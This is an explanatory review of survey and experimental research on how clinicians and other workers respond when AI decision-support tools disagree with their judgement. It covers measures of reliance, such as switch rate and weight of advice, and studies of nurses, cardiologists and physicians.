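# When professionals and AI tools disagree: what workers say, what they do, and how scenarios can find out

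## What it means to defer to, override or query an AI tool

AI decision-support tools give workers AI recommendations, which are proposed decisions or judgements that the worker may accept or reject. Clinicians get suggested diagnoses, judges get risk assessments when they set bail, and loan officers get credit scores. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that a person is usually kept in charge to override the tool when it is wrong. Researchers who study whether people manage this took much of their vocabulary from older work on human advisers and automated machinery. A conflict occurs when the worker's own judgement differs from the AI recommendation.

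Suppose a nurse on a general ward thinks a patient is getting worse. The patient is paler and more restless than in the morning, though the vital signs have hardly changed. The hospital uses the National Early Warning Score, a British points system for vital signs, and the patient's total is 2. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) classes totals from 0 to 4 as low risk, unless a single vital sign scores 3. The score is much simpler than a machine-learning alert, since a nurse can add it up by hand, but she would face the same disagreement with an alert that showed "low risk".

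She defers if she adopts the low rating in place of her own judgement and keeps the patient on routine checks, which at this score are at least every four to six hours. She overrides if she acts on her own judgement against the rating and calls the medical team now. She queries if she delays the decision while she takes the vital signs again, asks what the score leaves out, or gets a senior colleague to come and look. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) allows any of these, because at a total of 1 to 4 the registered nurse decides whether to monitor more often or escalate.

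Workers who are allowed to override a tool may still be reluctant to do so. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 nurses and doctors at two Brisbane hospitals that used a similar score. Staff could call the emergency team at any time, but one theme of the interviews was a reluctance to act when their view diverged from the score.

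Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse who was helping out in the emergency department of his Nevada hospital. The hospital's AI system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, concluded that her kidneys could not cope with the volume, and refused when the charge nurse told him to go ahead. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart's refusal was an override. The physician's order neither followed the protocol nor simply refused it, and most ways of measuring these decisions have trouble with such responses.

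### Trust, stated responses and observed responses

Trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person vulnerable, according to an older definition from automation research that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how far a person's decisions follow the AI recommendation. A person can easily have one without the other. In Schemmer and colleagues' examples, one client does not trust a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option available, while another trusts the adviser in general but thinks a particular piece of advice is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues add that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

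A stated response, which falls between an attitude and an act, is what a person says they would do in a described case. An observed response is what they do in an experiment or at work. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, explicitly measured stated responses. The nurses reported how strongly they intended to override alerts, but the study did not count how many they overrode.

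Researchers often collect stated responses with a scenario, a short description of a case given to a respondent (papers tend to call it a vignette). Many scenarios end in a forced choice, a question that makes the respondent pick one of a fixed set of options, with no neutral or "it depends" answer. Workshop facilitators sometimes ask the same kind of question through physical sorting, a group exercise in which people answer by standing in the part of the room that represents their choice.

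What people say about relying on AI somewhat predicts what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated with their tendency to follow its recommendations at r = 0.425, so in a linear model their answers explain only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) distrust such scales because people shade their answers towards what seems desirable and different people use the scales differently.

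*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. These people may never have disagreed with the system, so their trust scores give little idea of how they would handle a disagreement.

### Errors in both directions

Over-reliance is deferring to the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right. Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design*, illustrate the attitudes behind both with a loan officer. An officer who trusts a credit score too much accepts an applicant who then defaults, while one who trusts it too little dismisses the score without looking into it and turns down people who should have had the loan.

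Some authors use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to describe a whole pattern of decisions rather than single ones. Schoeffer and colleagues, for instance, call it under-reliance when a person follows 60 percent of the recommendations of a tool that is right 70 percent of the time. That person may well have followed several wrong recommendations, and following each one counts as over-reliance when decisions are judged case by case. The case-by-case sense is more useful here because a professional meets conflicts one at a time.

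Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The first may lead to over-reliance and the second to under-reliance, but these errors can also have other causes. A doctor who checks a recommendation carefully, finds nothing wrong and follows it into a mistake has over-relied without showing any bias. Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, list several sources of aversion from earlier studies, including that people are more sensitive to an algorithm's errors than to a human's and often lose trust in it faster. Both errors can occur in one workplace. In interviews with 16 nurses at a British hospital, Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use*, found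 that junior nurses leaned too heavily on the early warning score and senior nurses managed deteriorating patients by themselves.

Neither a high rate of deferring nor a high rate of overriding is good in itself, because the better choice depends on who is more likely to be right in the case at hand. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Who Should I Trust* that designers often warn users when the tool's confidence is low, which is poor advice if the user is even less likely to be right.

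Judging a tool's recommendations case by case helps only if some of its errors are detectable, as when Hart could see the catheter. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might learn to spot, from random ones, which do not. If all of a tool's errors were random, a person could not sort its good recommendations from its bad ones, and the best policy would be to follow whichever is right more often on average, the person or the tool.

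### Measuring reliance

Most of the measures need the same procedure, which psychologists developed to study human advice. The person answers alone, sees the recommendation, and answers again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it. Without the first answer, nobody can tell deferring from agreeing. A radiologist who sees "malignant" on the screen and writes "malignant" may have thought so anyway. The procedure is somewhat unrealistic, since in many jobs the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that people may anchor on their own first guess.

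The simplest measure is the switch rate (papers usually say "switch fraction"):

switch rate = conflicts in which the person adopts the tool's answer ÷ all conflicts

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses that formula. Raees and Papangelis describe the measure more loosely, as a percentage of decisions, and the denominator makes a large difference. Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree in 100 of 400 cases, and the doctor switches to the tool's answer in 60 of them and leaves the other 300 answers unchanged. The same behaviour then gives a switch rate of 60 percent of conflicts or 15 percent of all cases, and an agreement fraction (the share of all final decisions that match the tool) of 90 percent.

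For estimates on a scale there is the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) credits in this setting to a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

A planner who first puts a job at 40 days, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 days towards the tool, and scores 0.75. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and adopting it outright scores 1. Moving away from the advice gives a negative score, and if the advice equals the first estimate the score is undefined. Shafti and colleagues, who asked people to predict school pupils' grades, used the plain difference between final and first answers. Dividing that difference by the gap between the first answer and the advice adjusts for how far away the advice was, since a shift of 15 is large when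 the gap is 20 and small when it is 100. A mean score of 0.5 may come from a group in which everyone went halfway, or from one in which half the people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it.

Neither measure takes account of who was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed a pair:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the tool's correct answer ÷ cases in which the person started wrong and the tool was right

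relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept their own correct answer ÷ cases in which the person started right and the tool was wrong

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and they can differ widely. They were about 0.30 and 0.72 among people in the paper's own experiment who saw recommendations without explanations.

### A hundred conflicts

An invented example shows how the measures fit together. A physician chooses among several possible diagnoses, and in 100 cases the tool proposes a different one from hers. Later evidence shows that the tool was right in 70 of these cases, the physician in 20, and neither in 10. (Two different answers can both be wrong only if there are more than two possible answers.) She defers in 50 of the 70 cases where the tool was right, and keeps her own diagnosis in 15 of the 20 where she was right.

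| Behaviour in the 100 conflicts | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always overrides | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| The physician | 0.71 | 0.75 | 65 |
| Always defers | 1 | 0 | 70 |
| Sorts perfectly | 1 | 1 | 90 |

Her two scores look respectable, but she would have done better by deferring every time, because the tool was right much more often than she was. Her overrides corrected 15 wrong recommendations but rejected 20 correct ones. With the same 15 corrections, she would have needed to defer in at least 56 of the 70 cases where the tool was right to beat always deferring. If the numbers were reversed, so that she was right in 70 cases and the tool in 20, always overriding would give 70 correct decisions and always deferring would give 20. Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance is that the person and tool together do better than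 either alone, and she doesn't meet it.

The switch rate would not show any of this. Suppose she also defers in five of the ten cases in which both are wrong, which makes 60 switches in all. Somebody with that switch rate could get as few as 30 conflicts right or as many as 80, depending on which 60 they switched on. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a tool is right in seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations. The person could get anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of the decisions right. If they cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, they would get 58 percent right on average, well below the tool's 70 percent.

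The example is simpler than a real ward in two ways. The physician learns the 70 and the 20 only afterwards, so she could not have known that deferring every time was the better policy. Counting right answers also treats a missed deterioration and an unnecessary call to the emergency team as equal mistakes, which no hospital would do.

### Where querying goes

None of the measures in that table capture querying, because they use only a first answer, a recommendation and a final answer. If the physician orders a scan and follows its result, the record shows only that she switched to the tool's diagnosis or kept her own. If a blood test leads her to move an estimate halfway to the recommendation, her weight of advice is 0.5, even though she may have given the recommendation itself no weight. Forced-choice questions can also miss querying when their only options are "follow" and "reject".

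The loss is worst in the ten cases in which both were wrong. Deferring and overriding both give a wrong diagnosis there, and only a query could lead to the right one. If she had queried all ten and found the answer in six, she would have had 71 right, one more than by always deferring. Schemmer and colleagues deliberately leave such cases out of both their ratios, on the ground that reaching a correct answer from two wrong ones is "less a matter of reliance than of human-AI collaboration". That is a fair way to limit the measure to reliance, but it excludes the outcome that Hart's patient got.

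Raees and Papangelis say that people's ability to contest or change a recommendation is one of the things experiments have under-explored. Lee and Sinchaisri found a range of responses in the comments of 247 people who had played a kitchen-management game and received a counterintuitive tip from an algorithm. Some players treated the tip as a rule, and others tried it for a round to see whether it worked. One ignored it at first, ran into trouble, and then tried it.

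## What professionals say they would do when the tool disagrees

On 14 October 2019, 844 new medical students in Munich filled in a paper questionnaire about AI. One question was about a physician and a "well-tested and accurate AI algorithm" that disagree about a treatment. *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that 82.5 percent of the students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, and 8.4 percent that the algorithm's should.

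These students said what should happen in principle, which can differ from what they would do. Their median age was 19, and they were in their first semester, with no diagnoses of their own for a tool to contradict. Nearly two thirds did not feel well informed about AI in medicine, and all of them answered three years before ChatGPT came out. Since 92 percent of those registered for the course took part, the result represents new medical students in Munich in 2019 well, but it gives little idea of how working doctors handle disagreement with a tool.

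The students rated each of three statements from 1 to 9, and McLennan and colleagues counted ratings above the midpoint as agreement. The third statement was that the patient should choose which judgement to follow, and 30.5 percent agreed. Agreement with the three statements adds up to about 121 percent, so some students must have agreed with more than one. None of the statements mentioned a further test or a second opinion.

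The preference for the physician may have had more to do with responsibility than with doubts about the tool. Almost nine in ten students agreed that reducing medical errors was an important possible advantage of AI. But 82 percent agreed that uncertainty about who is liable for an error was a disadvantage, and 97 percent wanted legal rules on liability.

Nurses in Saudi Arabia gave a similar answer. In *Assessing Nurses' Knowledge Regarding the Application of Artificial Intelligence Among Nursing Practice*, most said they would follow the doctor if the doctor and the AI disagreed. The question left out the nurses' own judgement, and their answers may reflect the hierarchy they work in as much as their views of AI.

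### General questions to the wider workforce

Surveys of the general workforce also tend to show a preference for people. O'Bannon's *Workplace Trust in AI* (2026) describes a poll by Resume Now, an AI résumé builder, in which 72 percent of respondents said they would follow a coworker over an AI if the two gave conflicting answers. The other 28 percent would follow the AI, so nobody could answer that they would ask the coworker for reasons. Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) reports that the sample was 1,006 employed US adults, a quarter of whom said they did not use AI at work.

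The same poll's headline is that 97 percent of workers rely on human judgement first. This figure combines the 74 percent who start a work decision with their own judgement and the 23 percent who start with coworkers or managers. O'Bannon writes that workers "double down on human judgment" when decisions are urgent and high-stakes, but 7 percent rely most on AI for those decisions, compared with 3 percent who start with AI in general. The two questions are worded differently, so the rise may mean little, but it is not evidence that workers rely less on AI under pressure.

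In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne asked how much say AI should have in managerial decisions such as hiring, promotions and pay rises. The university and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG funded the study, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The largest group, 45 percent, chose a split of 75 percent human and 25 percent AI. Another 29 percent chose an even split, 14 percent wanted humans alone to decide, and 12 percent wanted AI to have most or all of the say.

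A 75/25 split is hard to interpret when the manager and the tool disagree. For a pay rise, it could work like a weight of advice of 0.25, with the manager moving a quarter of the way towards the tool's figure. But in a yes-or-no decision such as hiring, a human vote worth 75 percent would always win. Respondents probably meant something vaguer, such as that a person should be in charge and should listen to the tool.

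Other polls do not cover disagreements with the tool. In a Harris Poll for the staffing company Express Employment Professionals (2026), 76 percent of 1,002 US hiring managers wanted people involved in deciding who gets laid off. The result does not show what they think a manager should do when the software selects a different person than the manager would.

### What 61 cardiologists would do

Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 UK consultant cardiologists about a decision they make regularly. All had expertise in stress echocardiography, which uses ultrasound to compare the heart's movement before and during stress from exercise or a drug. The cardiologist looks for parts of the heart wall that move abnormally under stress, which suggests coronary artery disease. The researchers recruited the respondents through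 a commercial survey panel, which paid them. Just over half already used AI tools in cardiac care.

Each cardiologist answered two scenarios. In one, they had diagnosed coronary artery disease and the AI tools contradicted them. In the other, they had found no disease and the AI tools diagnosed it. The scenarios concerned AI tools in general rather than a particular product. The cardiologists wrote in their own words about the risks of following the AI recommendation and what further action they would take.

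In both scenarios, cardiologists most often said they would order more investigations. Many would ask a colleague for advice or a second opinion, or look through the patient's records and other test results. Fewer would repeat the test or re-examine the existing information, and a small number would take no further action. Nearly all these replies involve further checking. Simply accepting the tool's result was not among the themes the researchers identified.

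The paper ranks these replies but doesn't report how many people gave each, so the most common one may not have come from a majority. The question may also have encouraged querying, since people asked about further actions will probably name one. Respondents to a questionnaire can also say they would order a test without having to deal with a waiting list or ask a patient to come back the next week.

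The risks the cardiologists named depended on the direction of the disagreement. When the tool contradicted a diagnosis of disease, they most often feared an inaccurate diagnosis or the wrong treatment, which could harm the patient. They also thought the tools lacked information about the individual patient, were inadequately trained, and were at an early stage of development. Some mentioned legal liability, because the cardiologist remains responsible whatever the tool recommends. Others saw little risk because the recommendation is not binding.

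When the tool found disease that the cardiologists had not, they again feared an inaccurate diagnosis, but this time one that would lead to too much care. They distinguished services that would neither help nor harm the patient from treatment that could cause injury. One answer read: "Overtreatment, possible side effects of therapy, patient anxiety."

Mahdavi and colleagues asked only about the risks of following the tool. Overriding it has risks too, and in the second scenario the obvious one is sending a patient home with a narrowed artery. Cardiologists surely know this, and it may be why so many said they would investigate further, but their answers about risk can't confirm that reason.

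### How sure they would need to be

The cardiologists also said how confident they would need to be in their initial diagnosis, from 1 to 100 percent, to disregard the tool and take no further action. The average was 69 percent when the tool contradicted a diagnosis of disease and 65 percent when it contradicted a finding of no disease. One might expect the second figure to be higher if missing a disease is the worse mistake, but a four-point gap in a sample of 61 is weak evidence of a real difference.

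Whether 65 to 69 percent is a sensible threshold depends on how accurate the tool is. Suppose the diagnosis is yes or no, the cardiologist's confidence is accurate, and her errors are independent of the tool's. Then, when they disagree, she is more likely to be right than the tool exactly when her confidence is higher than the tool's accuracy. If she is 69 percent sure and the tool is right 60 percent of the time, she has about a 60 percent chance of being right. If the tool is right 90 percent of the time, her chance drops to about 20 percent, and taking no further action would be reckless.

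The scenarios did not give the tool's accuracy, so each cardiologist had to imagine it. By this calculation, a cardiologist who just met the 69 percent bar would have an even chance of being wrong when disagreeing with a tool that was only 69 percent accurate. That seems odd given all those extra investigations. Perhaps the respondents thought that current tools were poor, or perhaps they meant their confidence after taking the disagreement into account. The second reading would make the bar more reasonable.

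Cardiologists with more confidence in AI tools said they would need to be surer of their own diagnosis to overrule the tool. In the scenario where the tool contradicted a diagnosis of disease, each extra point of confidence in AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with a threshold 7.7 percentage points higher (P = 0.02). Years of experience, the number of stress tests reviewed each month and current use of AI made no significant difference.

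This result is what one would expect, because a doctor who thinks the tool is usually right should want better grounds before ignoring it. Mahdavi and colleagues nevertheless call it paradoxical. It also suggests that the cardiologists' answers are consistent, since their general attitude to AI matches what they say about a particular conflict.

According to the paper's discussion, the effect was strongest when the AI suggested disease that the cardiologist had not identified. In the paper's results, however, the effect was weaker in that scenario, at 4.6 points, and not statistically significant (P = 0.22). The estimates for both scenarios are positive but imprecise. The safest reading is that confidence in AI probably raises the threshold somewhat, and that the survey is too small to tell whether the direction of the disagreement matters.

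### How often the conflict arises

The same paper has data on actual disagreements from PROTEUS, a randomised trial. In the trial's AI arm, a system called EchoGo Pro analysed ultrasound images from 854 patients and rated each as high or low risk of severe coronary artery disease. It rejected a scan if the image quality was too poor.

| Cardiologist's reading | Tool: high risk | Tool: low risk | Tool rejected the scan |
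|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| No disease | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The cardiologist and the tool both gave a verdict on 625 scans, agreeing on 512 (82 percent) and disagreeing on 113. Mahdavi and colleagues report 60 percent agreement because they count all 854 scans, including 222 that the tool rejected. On a rejected scan, the cardiologist has no verdict to defer to or override.

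Even the 82 percent slightly overstates how well the tool and the cardiologists agreed, because most patients had no disease on either reading. If each had found disease at the same rate as in the trial but had picked the patients independently, they would still have agreed on about 74 percent of scans. The tool rated 115 of the patients whom the cardiologist called positive, and it put 77 of them at low risk. That is about twice the number of patients in whom the tool found disease and the cardiologist did not.

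Conflicts were more common among patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known coronary disease. Patients with known coronary disease had about half the odds of agreement of other patients. This fits the cardiologists' complaint that AI tools lack the patient's context, since EchoGo Pro works from images while a cardiologist also knows the history. The explanation could also be simpler, because sicker patients probably have more positive readings, and disagreements tend to occur on positive readings.

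The trial analysis compares the two verdicts only with each other, so it cannot show who was right in the 113 conflicts. It also does not cover what the cardiologists did next, and the survey was about AI tools in general, so nobody can check the survey's answers against the trial.

The UK performs 61,000 of these scans a year, according to the paper. If the trial's rate of conflict held everywhere, there would be about 8,000 conflicts a year, and most of the cardiologists' stated responses would mean more work for somebody on each one. Mahdavi and colleagues warn that frequent disagreement may increase testing and costs.

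### Nurses and the fear of both errors

Unlike the cardiologists, Canadian community health nurses were asked about both kinds of mistake. In *Community Health Nurses' Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada*, 77.7 percent of 202 respondents were concerned about their professional accountability if the AI gave a wrong recommendation, and 73.8 percent were concerned if a nurse dismissed a correct one. Nurses who rated their knowledge of AI as not good were more likely to worry about a nurse dismissing a correct recommendation.

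These answers are about worry and don't show what the nurses would do. But they suggest that a professional can feel exposed whichever way she decides. That gives her a good reason to query, since she can point to a second opinion or a repeat measurement later if the decision turns out badly.

The Romanian nurses in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* answered more specific questions, based on eight short scenarios. In one, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk. For each scenario, the nurses rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to override, dismiss or modify the recommendation, so totals could range from 8 to 40. Nurses with low alert fatigue, meaning that repeated alerts had not dulled their response, averaged 9.4, close to the minimum. Those with high alert fatigue averaged 18.9, about twice as high but still below the scale's midpoint of 24.

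Most of these nurses said they were unlikely to override. The paper describes 32 percent of them as resistant to AI, but this is best read as resistant compared with their colleagues. Their answers seem inconsistent with the general surveys, in which large majorities side with people over the machine. The paper notes that some nurses may have understated their willingness to ignore alerts. Fewer than one in five had any formal training on the hospital's AI tools, so the scenarios may have been close to hypothetical for many of them.

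Like the measures of reliance, the scale doesn't record whether someone would seek more information before deciding, so a nurse who would look at the patient first could get the same score as one who obeys every alert.

Most surveys that ask a specific occupation about conflicts between AI and professional judgement come from medicine and nursing. They are a poor guide to what lawyers, teachers, social workers or judges would say, because occupations differ in how they can resolve a disagreement. A judge can't order another scan, and a teacher may have no colleague free to look at a disputed essay.

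### What workers admit to

Workers' answers are less flattering when surveys ask what they have done than when surveys ask about principle. GoTo's *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,250 full-time knowledge workers and 1,250 IT decision-makers in ten countries. Of the knowledge workers, 43 percent said they had used AI output despite suspecting that it was low quality or contained errors or fabricated information. Another 20 percent said they might, and 37 percent said they would not.

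This is the closest the workforce surveys come to measuring deference to a tool when the worker disagrees with it, since these workers had doubts and used the output anyway. It isn't quite the same, because low-quality output may be dull rather than wrong, and some of these workers may have corrected the text before using it. A poor sentence in an internal email also matters much less than a wrong diagnosis.

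Employees' reasons had little to do with believing the tool. While 28 percent said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, 42 percent would rather risk making mistakes with AI than be seen as slow or replaceable. Almost a third felt an unspoken pressure to trust AI and keep quiet about its mistakes, and 14 percent said they had reported an AI error to a manager and been told to stay quiet. GoTo sells AI-enabled communications and IT support software, and its report ends by recommending better AI tools and training. It has an interest in presenting careless use as a problem that products like its own can solve, although a vendor might also want to play down how often AI output is wrong.

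Gillespie and colleagues found similar habits in their much larger sample. Among employees who use AI at work, 66 percent said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, 42 percent at least sometimes and 24 percent only rarely. Fifty-six percent said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work. On average, only about half said they regularly engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying its accuracy or considering its limitations.

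In the researchers' statistical model, employees with more trust in AI at work were less likely to engage with it critically, and those with more AI literacy were more likely to. Training seems to have mixed effects. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to evaluate AI critically most of the time (53 percent versus 40), but they were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63 percent versus 46), even after the researchers accounted for how often employees used AI. A single lapse can count as complacent use, so a usually careful person could easily belong to both groups.

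An earlier Resume Now survey of more than 1,000 US workers, the *AI Oversight Gap Report*, found that 35 percent rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. This matters for all the conflict questions, because a worker who does not check the output may never notice that she disagrees with it. The 72 percent who said they would side with a coworker were told about the conflict, but at work they would first have to notice it themselves.

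### How far the question shapes the answer

People tend to say that humans should make the final decision when the question is general, and that they would check when they can answer freely. The surveys do not establish that the type of question causes this difference, because the Munich students and the British cardiologists also differed in age, experience, country and year.

A Brazilian survey comes closer to a test, because the same doctors answered two versions of a question that offered querying as an option. For *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, Giavina-Bianchi, Amaro and Machado (2024) emailed 7,457 physicians on the staff of a private hospital in São Paulo in 2022. The 181 who agreed to take part (2.4 percent) were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

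When the AI and physicians were described as equally accurate, 53.1 percent of the doctors wanted a third opinion and 44.4 percent would follow the physician. When the AI was described as more accurate, the share who would follow the physician fell to 18.1 percent and the share who wanted a third opinion rose to 67.5 percent. Only 18 of about 160 doctors would follow the AI in that case, up from 1 when accuracy was equal.

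This question was also general, so asking in general terms is not enough to make people say the human's judgment should take priority. The lack of a second-opinion option in the Munich questionnaire probably matters more, because some of the students who sided with the physician might have preferred that option if it had been offered.

Asking a colleague for a third opinion is not necessarily a way of avoiding the tool, because it can be a better choice than following the tool even when the colleague is less accurate. Suppose doctors are right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the tool is right 90 percent of the time, and all their errors are independent. When a doctor and the tool disagree, the tool is right 69 percent of the time. If the doctor asks a colleague and goes with the majority, the colleague has the deciding vote and is right 80 percent of the time. In practice,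 two doctors looking at the same image will often make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller.

The answer "I would get a second opinion" postpones the decision. If no colleague is free, or the extra test is inconclusive, the doctor still has to defer to the tool or override it, and neither the cardiologists nor the Brazilian doctors had to say which they would do then.

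## Which flaws in AI tools workers find least acceptable

When no second opinion is available, whether a worker defers to the tool or overrides it depends partly on what she thinks is wrong with it. She may think its output is often wrong or biased, or she may have no way to see how it reached its answer. She may worry about who can read the data she enters, the extra work the tool creates, losing control of the decision, or who will answer for a mistake. Researchers have asked workers to weigh these flaws in several ways, and the ranking changes with the question asked.

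Most of these studies measure which qualities people want in a tool, so they show only indirectly which flaws people reject. A nurse may rate transparency as very important and still use an opaque tool every day, or rate friendliness as unimportant when she actually dislikes it. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees using a scale that included "detrimental" as well as "not important", so respondents could report that kind of dislike. Respondents disagreed about whether AI should show warmth, take initiative or own outcomes. In interviews before the survey, people mostly described competence in AI as accuracy, and one interviewee did not want AI to make any decision alone.

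### Picking five principles out of eight

Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *AI Where It Matters*, surveyed 860 Microsoft developers in July 2025. For each kind of work they did, the developers picked the five most important of eight principles for AI tools. The limit matters because people who rate principles one at a time tend to call them all important.

| Principle | Share who picked it |
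|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 85% |
| Privacy and security | 77% |
| Transparency | 72% |
| Goal maintenance (keeping to the user's aims as they change) | 68% |
| AI accountability (a record of where output came from) | 67% |
| Steerability (the user can redirect the tool) | 67% |
| Fairness | 32% |
| Inclusiveness | 32% |

If developers had picked at random, each principle would have got 62.5 percent. Transparency, in third place, is less than ten points above that, and the three principles below it are even closer to 62.5 percent. The developers clearly put reliability first and fairness and inclusiveness last, but the order in the middle is much less certain.

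The paper also uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a developer with average experience and attitudes would be to pick each principle for development work, such as coding and debugging. The estimates are about 95 percent for reliability and 89 percent for privacy. These are not shares of respondents, and models that allow for differences between individuals usually give estimates further from 50 percent than the raw shares. For fairness, at the bottom of the list, the model's estimate is 17 percent for development work, while the raw share across all kinds of work is 32 percent.

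Developers' priorities varied by task. In the model, the chance of picking privacy rises to about 94 percent for testing, code review and security work. The chance of picking reliability falls for design and planning, but only from about 95 percent to about 90 percent. One developer who used AI for planning wrote, "I'm willing to tolerate errors". The chance of picking fairness rises from 17 percent to about 39 percent for documentation, mentoring and communication with clients. So developers seem to forgive errors more easily in ideas they will develop themselves, and to mind bias more in output that goes to other people.

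The eight principles don't cover two of the flaws above. None mentions extra work, and "AI accountability" means being able to trace where output came from, so the developers could not say how much they cared about who takes the blame. Developers who didn't choose a principle would not necessarily accept the matching flaw. One thought all eight mattered but chose principles such as reliability because "the basics aren't even done well". The researchers removed 24 replies from people with no experience of AI tools, so the results leave out anyone who had refused to start using them.

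### Ranking five qualities, then choosing between two

In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,708 Chinese physicians about AI that prescribes drugs. The physicians ranked five qualities from 1, the most important, to 5. Convenience in the workflow (little extra work), which the paper calls expediency, had an average rank of 1.9 and proven efficacy 2.0. Explainability averaged 3.5, governance 3.7 and transparency 3.8.

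Many physicians ranked something other than convenience or efficacy in their top two. Those two had an average rank of about 1.95, and the other three averaged about 3.67. If every physician had put convenience and efficacy in the top two, the averages would have been 1.5 and 4. The differences among the bottom three are small.

For a tool to be convenient, 61 percent of the physicians said it must be part of the clinical workflow, 49 percent said it should shorten their hours without harming care, and 39 percent said it should not add to their workload. On efficacy, 48 percent wanted developers to use data from patients like their own. That resembles the British cardiologists' worry that AI tools lack information about the individual patient.

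Transparency came last, but 81 percent of the physicians said they would need at least some technical details of how the model was developed before deciding whether to adopt it. A person can rank transparency below other qualities and still require some of it.

Explainability also looks more important in the detailed question about it, where 47.0 percent said the tool must explain its reasoning when its recommendation conflicts with their opinion, and 47.1 percent said they need to understand how it turns patient data into recommendations. The question was forced-choice, so the other 53 percent would not necessarily accept an unexplained conflict. Zhang, Qi and colleagues also divided the physicians into "pragmatists", of whom 65 percent wanted an explanation of conflicts, and "optimists", of whom about 29 percent did. But they formed the groups partly from answers to this same question,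 which accounts for some of the difference.

The physicians also had to choose whether it was more important to them that a medical AI system "is efficacious in delivering what it promises" or that it "does not affect my autonomy as a physician". Autonomy was the choice of 65.8 percent. It could not have come first in the ranking because it was not among the five qualities.

The paper takes this result to mean that most physicians prefer AI that proposes a prescription for them to accept, change or veto over AI that prescribes alone. That is plausible, but neither statement mentions a veto or a fully autonomous system. The physicians may also have given up less than it seems by making this choice. A doctor who keeps her autonomy can protect herself from a poor tool by ignoring its output, which she could not do without that autonomy.

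Hospital administrators invited the participants. Three quarters of them worked in top-tier hospitals, and 85 percent had already used medical AI. Zhang, Qi and colleagues think that the people who dropped out or answered carelessly were probably less enthusiastic than the rest. Physicians who dislike AI may therefore be under-represented, and they might have ranked the five qualities differently.

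### Choice experiments with clinicians

In a discrete choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between invented products that differ in several features, and researchers use their choices to estimate how much each feature matters. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 of these experiments. Most involved patients or the public, but eight involved health professionals.

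| Respondents | Use of the AI tool | Feature that counted most |
|---|---|---|
| 91 primary care providers, US | Breast cancer screening | Effectiveness |
| 66 radiologists, US | Breast cancer screening | Effectiveness |
| The same 66 radiologists | Breast cancer diagnosis | Effectiveness |
| 82 radiation oncology professionals, Australia | Treatment | Effectiveness |
| 39 medical staff, China | Eye disease screening | Interaction |
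| 362 clinicians, Ghana | Decision support | Interaction |
| 109 trauma surgeons, Netherlands | Decision support | Presentation format |
| 114 physicians, Germany | Decision support | Response time |

(The review gives a single result for the Chinese medical staff and a separate group of local residents.)

Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that effectiveness comes first for every group, but among professionals it came first in only four of the eight experiments, and in none of the three on decision support. "Interaction" is a broad category that includes whether the AI works alone or with a clinician, so it overlaps with loss of control.

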